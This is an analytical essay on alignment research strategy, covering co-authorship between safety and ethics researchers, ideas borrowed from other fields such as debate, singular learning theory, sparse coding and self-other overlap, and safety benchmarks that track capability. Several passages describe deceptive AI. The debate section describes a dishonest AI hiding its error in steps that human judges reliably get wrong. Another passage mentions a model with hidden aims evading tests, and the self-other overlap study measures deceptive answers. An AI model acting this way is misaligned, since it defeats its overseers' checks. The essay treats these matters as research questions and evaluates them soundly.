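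The evidence on foresight favours a modest version of the proposal. NIH reviewers could hardly rank good grants, and specialists disagreed widely about some alignment areas, so an official ranking of agendas would probably be unreliable, and it might do harm if many funders followed it and made the same mistake. Planners are more likely to be useful if they collect facts that no single researcher has time to gather, such as which directions people abandoned and why, how many people work on each one now, and what result would persuade its supporters to stop. One percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or £270,000, would probably pay for someone to find out what happened to the 740 or more proposals it rejected.

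## What alignment research has gained from other fields

Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that alignment researchers have borrowed from other disciplines and what came of each, though it would be the clearest test of intersection work. Two partial substitutes are co-authorship data and Arb Research's 2025 catalogue of alignment agendas, which sometimes names the discipline an idea came from.

### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

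In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often people cross between safety research, which deals with deceptive models and loss of control, and ethics research, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. They began with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They counted papers with only one kind of keyword as pure safety or pure ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed.

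Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people on the same side, safety or ethics. If the sides were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is real. The 83.1% matches the separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) exactly if the calculation has only two groups. But 51% of the authors had keywords from both lists in their papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or put each of them on one side, and both choices hide the fact that some people work on both sides.

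Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) This is weak evidence that contact between the fields depends on a few go-betweens, because the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect authors in general. The share of safety–ethics pairs who can reach each other within five steps is better evidence of a divide. It is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

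These figures describe co-authorship, and they can't show whether working across fields is useful. They leave out preprints, journals and people who read the other side's work without co-authoring papers. They also cover only one boundary, and AE Studio wants to cross a different one, between machine learning and neuroscience.

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, mixed review panels and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call these plans premature, because separation between two groups doesn't show whether their aims conflict. They distinguish three aims that people call alignment: getting a model to reliably do what its developers intend, keeping deployed systems from making society worse, and preventing a very capable AI from taking control.

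A change that serves the second aim can harm the third. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation, but it may also make the model better informed about its own situation, which would help it evade tests if it had hidden aims. Jha and her co-authors accept that some projects suit everyone, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. Their case for conflict is theoretical, and they propose experiments to measure how often such trade-offs occur. In the meantime they favour separate reviewer pools, nearly the opposite of mixed panels. Researchers who only want to borrow a method can mostly ignore this dispute, since they don't need to share the aims of the people who developed it.

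### Agendas that name another discipline

Picking famous borrowings would bring back the survivorship problem, so this section uses a fixed rule: an agenda counts if its entry in the catalogue names another discipline, or a theory from one, as a source of ideas. At least nine of the roughly 70 agendas qualify, although the entry on representation geometry does so only through a cross-reference.

| Agenda | Source that the entry names | Outputs listed for 2025 |
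|---|---|---|
| Other interpretability | Renormalisation, from physics | 19 |
| Learning dynamics | Singular learning theory, from statistics | 14 |
| Representation structure and geometry | Computational mechanics, from physics | 13 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory | 12 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Liberal political thought | 8 |
| High-Actuation Spaces | Category theory, from mathematics | 7 |
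| Brain-like AI | Research on brain circuits | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | Research on brains and human learning | 6 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Complexity theory, game theory and learning theory | 4 |

The nine entries list 89 outputs, in a catalogue of about 800 links, and many of the 89 don't use the borrowed theory. The entries' estimated staff total between 76 and 209 FTEs, with some people counted twice, which is about as many as reverse engineering has alone.

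The rule excludes AE Studio's work and sparse coding, which gave the field sparse autoencoders but whose entry doesn't mention neuroscience. The rule is likely to miss successes because machine-learning researchers probably stop thinking of a borrowed idea as foreign once enough of them use it. It also misses failures, because people who abandon an idea seldom announce it. This section therefore looks at three cases that the rule selects, then at sparse coding and AE Studio's work.

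### Debate and complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has shown that a weak judge can check the work of much stronger parties if those parties compete. Debate applies this idea to AI. The entry on asymptotic guarantees lists some of the same work.

Suppose an AI offers an argument with a million steps and a person has time to check one. The AI has to state what it has established by the halfway point. A second AI either accepts that intermediate result, which puts the dispute in the second half, or rejects it, which puts the dispute in the first. They repeat this on the disputed half. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the person checks. A billion steps would need only 30 rounds.

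This procedure assumes that the honest AI can tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest one might build an argument so tangled that neither can find the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is false. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving designed a 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, partly to deal with this problem. The human judge is another weak point. If people check a single step correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are random, the honest side wins 95% of the time. But if people reliably get one kind of step wrong, a dishonest AI can hide its error there and win nearly every time.

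The people Arb Research names as working on debate include researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Their recent work consists of new protocols, experiments and a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one experiment, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that debate between AIs helped with assessing controversial claims. Developers are still some way from relying on debate to supervise a powerful model. The clearest gain so far is that complexity theory made the idea precise enough for critics to find its weak assumptions through reasoning, before anybody had spent much on building it.

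### Singular learning theory and computational mechanics

In many models, including neural networks, different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how such models learn.

If a model multiplies two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the correct product is zero, then every setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is perfect. With a loss of $(ab)^2$, about 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were $a^2+b^2$, which has a single best point, the share would be 0.008%, about 700 times smaller. The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how quickly this share shrinks as the loss threshold falls. A low $\lambda$ means that many settings are nearly as good as the best, so a learner is more likely to end up near one of them.

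For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the theory says that the preferred solution after $n$ examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss. Suppose a crude solution has $L=0.10$ and $\lambda=2$, and a better but more intricate one has $L=0.09$ and $\lambda=10$. Below about 7,100 examples the learner prefers the crude solution, and above that it switches to the intricate one. Researchers who use the theory look for such switches during training. They hope to notice when a model acquires a dangerous ability or a bad aim, and to intervene.

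The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 12 outputs for 2025 under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, and Jesse Hoogland or Daniel Murfet contributed to five of them. Both are also listed under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, so the ideas are reaching a second agenda, though partly through the same people. Joar Skalse published a critique in 2023. One remaining difficulty is that the theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, while developers train models by gradient descent. Another is that a change in $\lambda$ shows that something about the solution has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

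Computational mechanics, from physics, describes what an ideal predictor must track. An example is a machine that tosses one of two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and occasionally swaps them. To predict the next toss, an observer needs only the current probability that the biased coin is in use, not the whole history. If that probability starts at 50%, one head raises it to $0.45/(0.45+0.25)$, or 64%. Researchers can train a small model on the tosses and check whether its internal activity is arranged like the set of these probabilities. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues used this kind of probability updating to explain geometric patterns inside transformers.

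The check works because the experimenter built the machine and knows the right beliefs. Nobody knows the hidden states behind the text on the internet, so the check is much harder to apply to a commercial model. As with the other theory, a few people do much of the work. Four of the 13 outputs on representation geometry have Paul Riechers or Piotrowski as an author. Riechers, a physicist, and Murfet, a mathematician, are both using what they already knew, an approach supported by the evidence on changing fields. But after several years, neither theory seems to have produced a tool that developers routinely use.

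### Sparse coding

Neuroscientists proposed that the brain represents each scene with a small number of active cells out of a great many. The same assumption may explain how a language model can store more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers. A layer with two numbers can hold three concepts if each gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. When one concept is active with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along the other two gives −0.5, which the model can treat as zero. When two are active, reading along either of their directions gives 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and both numbers in the layer are zero. So this method works only if few concepts are active at once.

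A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It has many more units than the layer has numbers, and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\sum_i f_i,$$

where $x$ is the layer's activity, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, $f_i$ is how active unit $i$ is (never below zero), and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to explain each moment with as few units as possible.

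Sparse coding has spread further than any other idea that alignment has borrowed. Arb Research lists the funders of this work as "everyone, roughly", and researchers use a variant called a crosscoder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The problems that critics raised in 2025, including unstable features and Google DeepMind's poor results on practical tasks, have pushed some people toward simpler tools. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that uses probes and steering on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote one of the main statements of this approach. The backlash has also produced a satirical rap, which the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* discusses. The songwriter aims it at only two kinds of interpretability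 research, including sparse coding, and doesn't accept that interpretability is in worse shape than the rest of AI.

Neuroscience also had a way to check the results of sparse coding that language model research lacks. When neuroscientists applied the method to photographs in the 1990s, it produced features resembling the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Those cells had already been recorded, so the researchers could tell the method was finding something real. Language models have no independent list of the right features, so researchers judged the features by whether people could make sense of them. But features from models with random weights can also appear to make sense. The borrowed assumption that few features are active at once may still be correct, even if autoencoders are a poor way to find those features.

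### Self-other overlap

AE Studio's best-known result also comes from neuroscience. Some brain regions respond similarly when something happens to a person and when that person sees it happen to somebody else, and greater overlap seems to go with more empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a similar overlap in language models.

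1. They wrote pairs of prompts from three templates, one prompt about the model itself and a matching one about somebody else.
2. They ran the model on both and recorded its internal activity, $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$.
3. They adjusted the model to reduce $D(A_{\text{self}},A_{\text{other}})$, a measure of how different the two are.
4. They tested it on a written scenario that gives a model an opportunity to deceive.

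The researchers trained each of three models five times from different random starts and tested every version on 250 examples. Deceptive answers became rarer. Training all 15 versions took only about 65 minutes.

Earlier researchers had written the scenario to test deception, so a lower rate shows that the models became more honest in that kind of situation. It doesn't show whether a capable model with a reason to lie would also become more honest. It also doesn't show that the overlap matters, since ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers might work as well. Comparing the two methods on unfamiliar scenarios would settle much of this, and at this cost almost any research group could do it. The group would also need to check that the model can still tell its own beliefs from other people's, which it needs for teaching or negotiating.

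Shallow Review's entry on AE Studio lists two more papers from the period, one applying ideas from mechanics to language models and one on models' reports of subjective experience. It lists no critiques, while the entry on sparse coding lists five. The prosociality idea may have fewer faults, but more likely, few outsiders have looked for them. This is a drawback of neglected directions that the formula for neglectedness doesn't include. Sparse coding's many users found its problems within about two years, while a flaw in self-other overlap could go unnoticed for much longer.

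Sparse coding is by far the most cited of these borrowed ideas, but it isn't clear which of them has done the most to make models safer, or whether any has yet made much difference.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

How widely a method is adopted is an imperfect guide to progress because researchers often use benchmarks to judge whether it makes models safer. If a benchmark measures something else, researchers will end up citing the wrong work.

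Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They ran dozens of open models on standard tests of ability and measured each model's general capability with a single score, roughly a weighted average of the tests, that explains most of the differences between models. They then compared each safety benchmark with that score. According to the paper's accompanying summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

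With a correlation of 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores. A team could then raise its safety score just by training a somewhat more capable model, and publish the result as safety research. A problem that larger models solve hardly needs a separate field, and Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that don't improve with scale.

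The correlation can also arise because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can usually afford more safety training too. The two kinds of score could then rise together even if capability did not improve safety. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing equally capable models that have had different amounts of safety training.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that didn't separate the models or gave unreliable scores, then compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks on ethics and bias agreed more with capability tests than with other benchmarks on the same subject. Benchmarks on privacy and unsafe behaviour were also more closely related to capability tests than to others on the same subject,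 but more capable models tended to do worse on them. The main exceptions were benchmarks on refusing harmful requests and on refusing harmless ones, which measured something distinct. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can confuse bias with poor reasoning. In one question, the passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

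In one analysis, sharing a scoring method had about twice as large an effect on how alike two benchmarks were as sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). Desai and colleagues caution that safety benchmarks that agree weakly aren't necessarily badly made, because something like bias may have many unrelated parts.

Results for AI agents are similarly mixed. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the benchmarks had seemed to trade off against each other when only seven models were compared, but the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. With seven models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation between about −0.79 and 0.79. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks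 that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own initiative.

Premise 5, that what earns citations in science at large is a fair guide to what makes progress in alignment, therefore has a weakness. A paper can earn citations for raising a safety score that mostly reflects capability. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, but Desai and colleagues have released their scores for 39 safety benchmarks, so somebody could check whether the papers that introduced benchmarks that track capability are cited more than the others. A strong link would suggest that some of the citations in alignment go to capability research.

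This also matters for AE Studio's search for methods that make models both safer and more capable. A method that improved only capability would still score well on a safety benchmark that tracks capability. To demonstrate a gain in safety, the inventors of a new method would need to show that a model trained with it outscores an equally capable model trained without it, or use a benchmark whose scores don't rise with capability.

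### Three useful years or fifteen

The studies of unusual combinations raise a different problem for premise 5, because highly novel papers were slow to gain recognition and pulled ahead of ordinary ones only from about the fourth year. Biologists can wait that long, but an alignment paper may come too late to matter if people haven't noticed it before AI research is fully automated. Leaders of large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for that, according to Arb Research, and the earliest is little more than six months away.

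Suppose an ordinary paper does 10 units of good a year, starting one year after publication. A novel one does 14 a year and an exceptional one does 50, but both start four years after publication.

| Useful period | Ordinary paper | Novel paper | Exceptional novel paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 years | 50 | 28 | 100 |
| 10 years | 90 | 84 | 300 |
| 15 years | 140 | 154 | 550 |

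Over fifteen years the novel paper does 10% more good than the ordinary one, and over three years it does none. If it does $r$ times as much good a year, the two break even when the useful period is

$$T=\frac{4r-1}{r-1}$$

years. For $r=1.4$ this is 11.5 years, and for $r=5$ it is 4.75. It never falls below four, so with a three-year period no amount of extra quality makes up for the delay.

Few people are certain about the period, though. If there is a chance $q$ that it is three years and otherwise it is fifteen, the novel paper is the better choice when $q$ is below 41%. The exceptional paper is better even if $q$ is 95%, because it is worth so much over fifteen years. But nobody knows beforehand which paper will be exceptional. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the others do nothing, an attempt is worth 55 units on average over fifteen years, compared with 140 for the ordinary paper.

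This comparison assumes that papers become useful as late as they are cited. If people could use the novel paper after one year, even though its citations came late, it would do 28 units of good in three years, against 20 for the ordinary paper, and would be better over any period. Alignment has examples of both early and late use. Researchers took up emergent misalignment within months, but it was a surprising result from a familiar method, which is the easiest kind of novelty to absorb. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics require readers to learn new mathematics first, and are still used mainly by a few specialists.

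Funders who expect research to be useful for only a short period could therefore ask applicants who bring a theory from another field what they could show a developer within a year. For singular learning theory, a good answer would be a training run in which the learning coefficient indicated a harmful change before ordinary evaluations did. For self-other overlap, it would be a comparison with ordinary honesty training.
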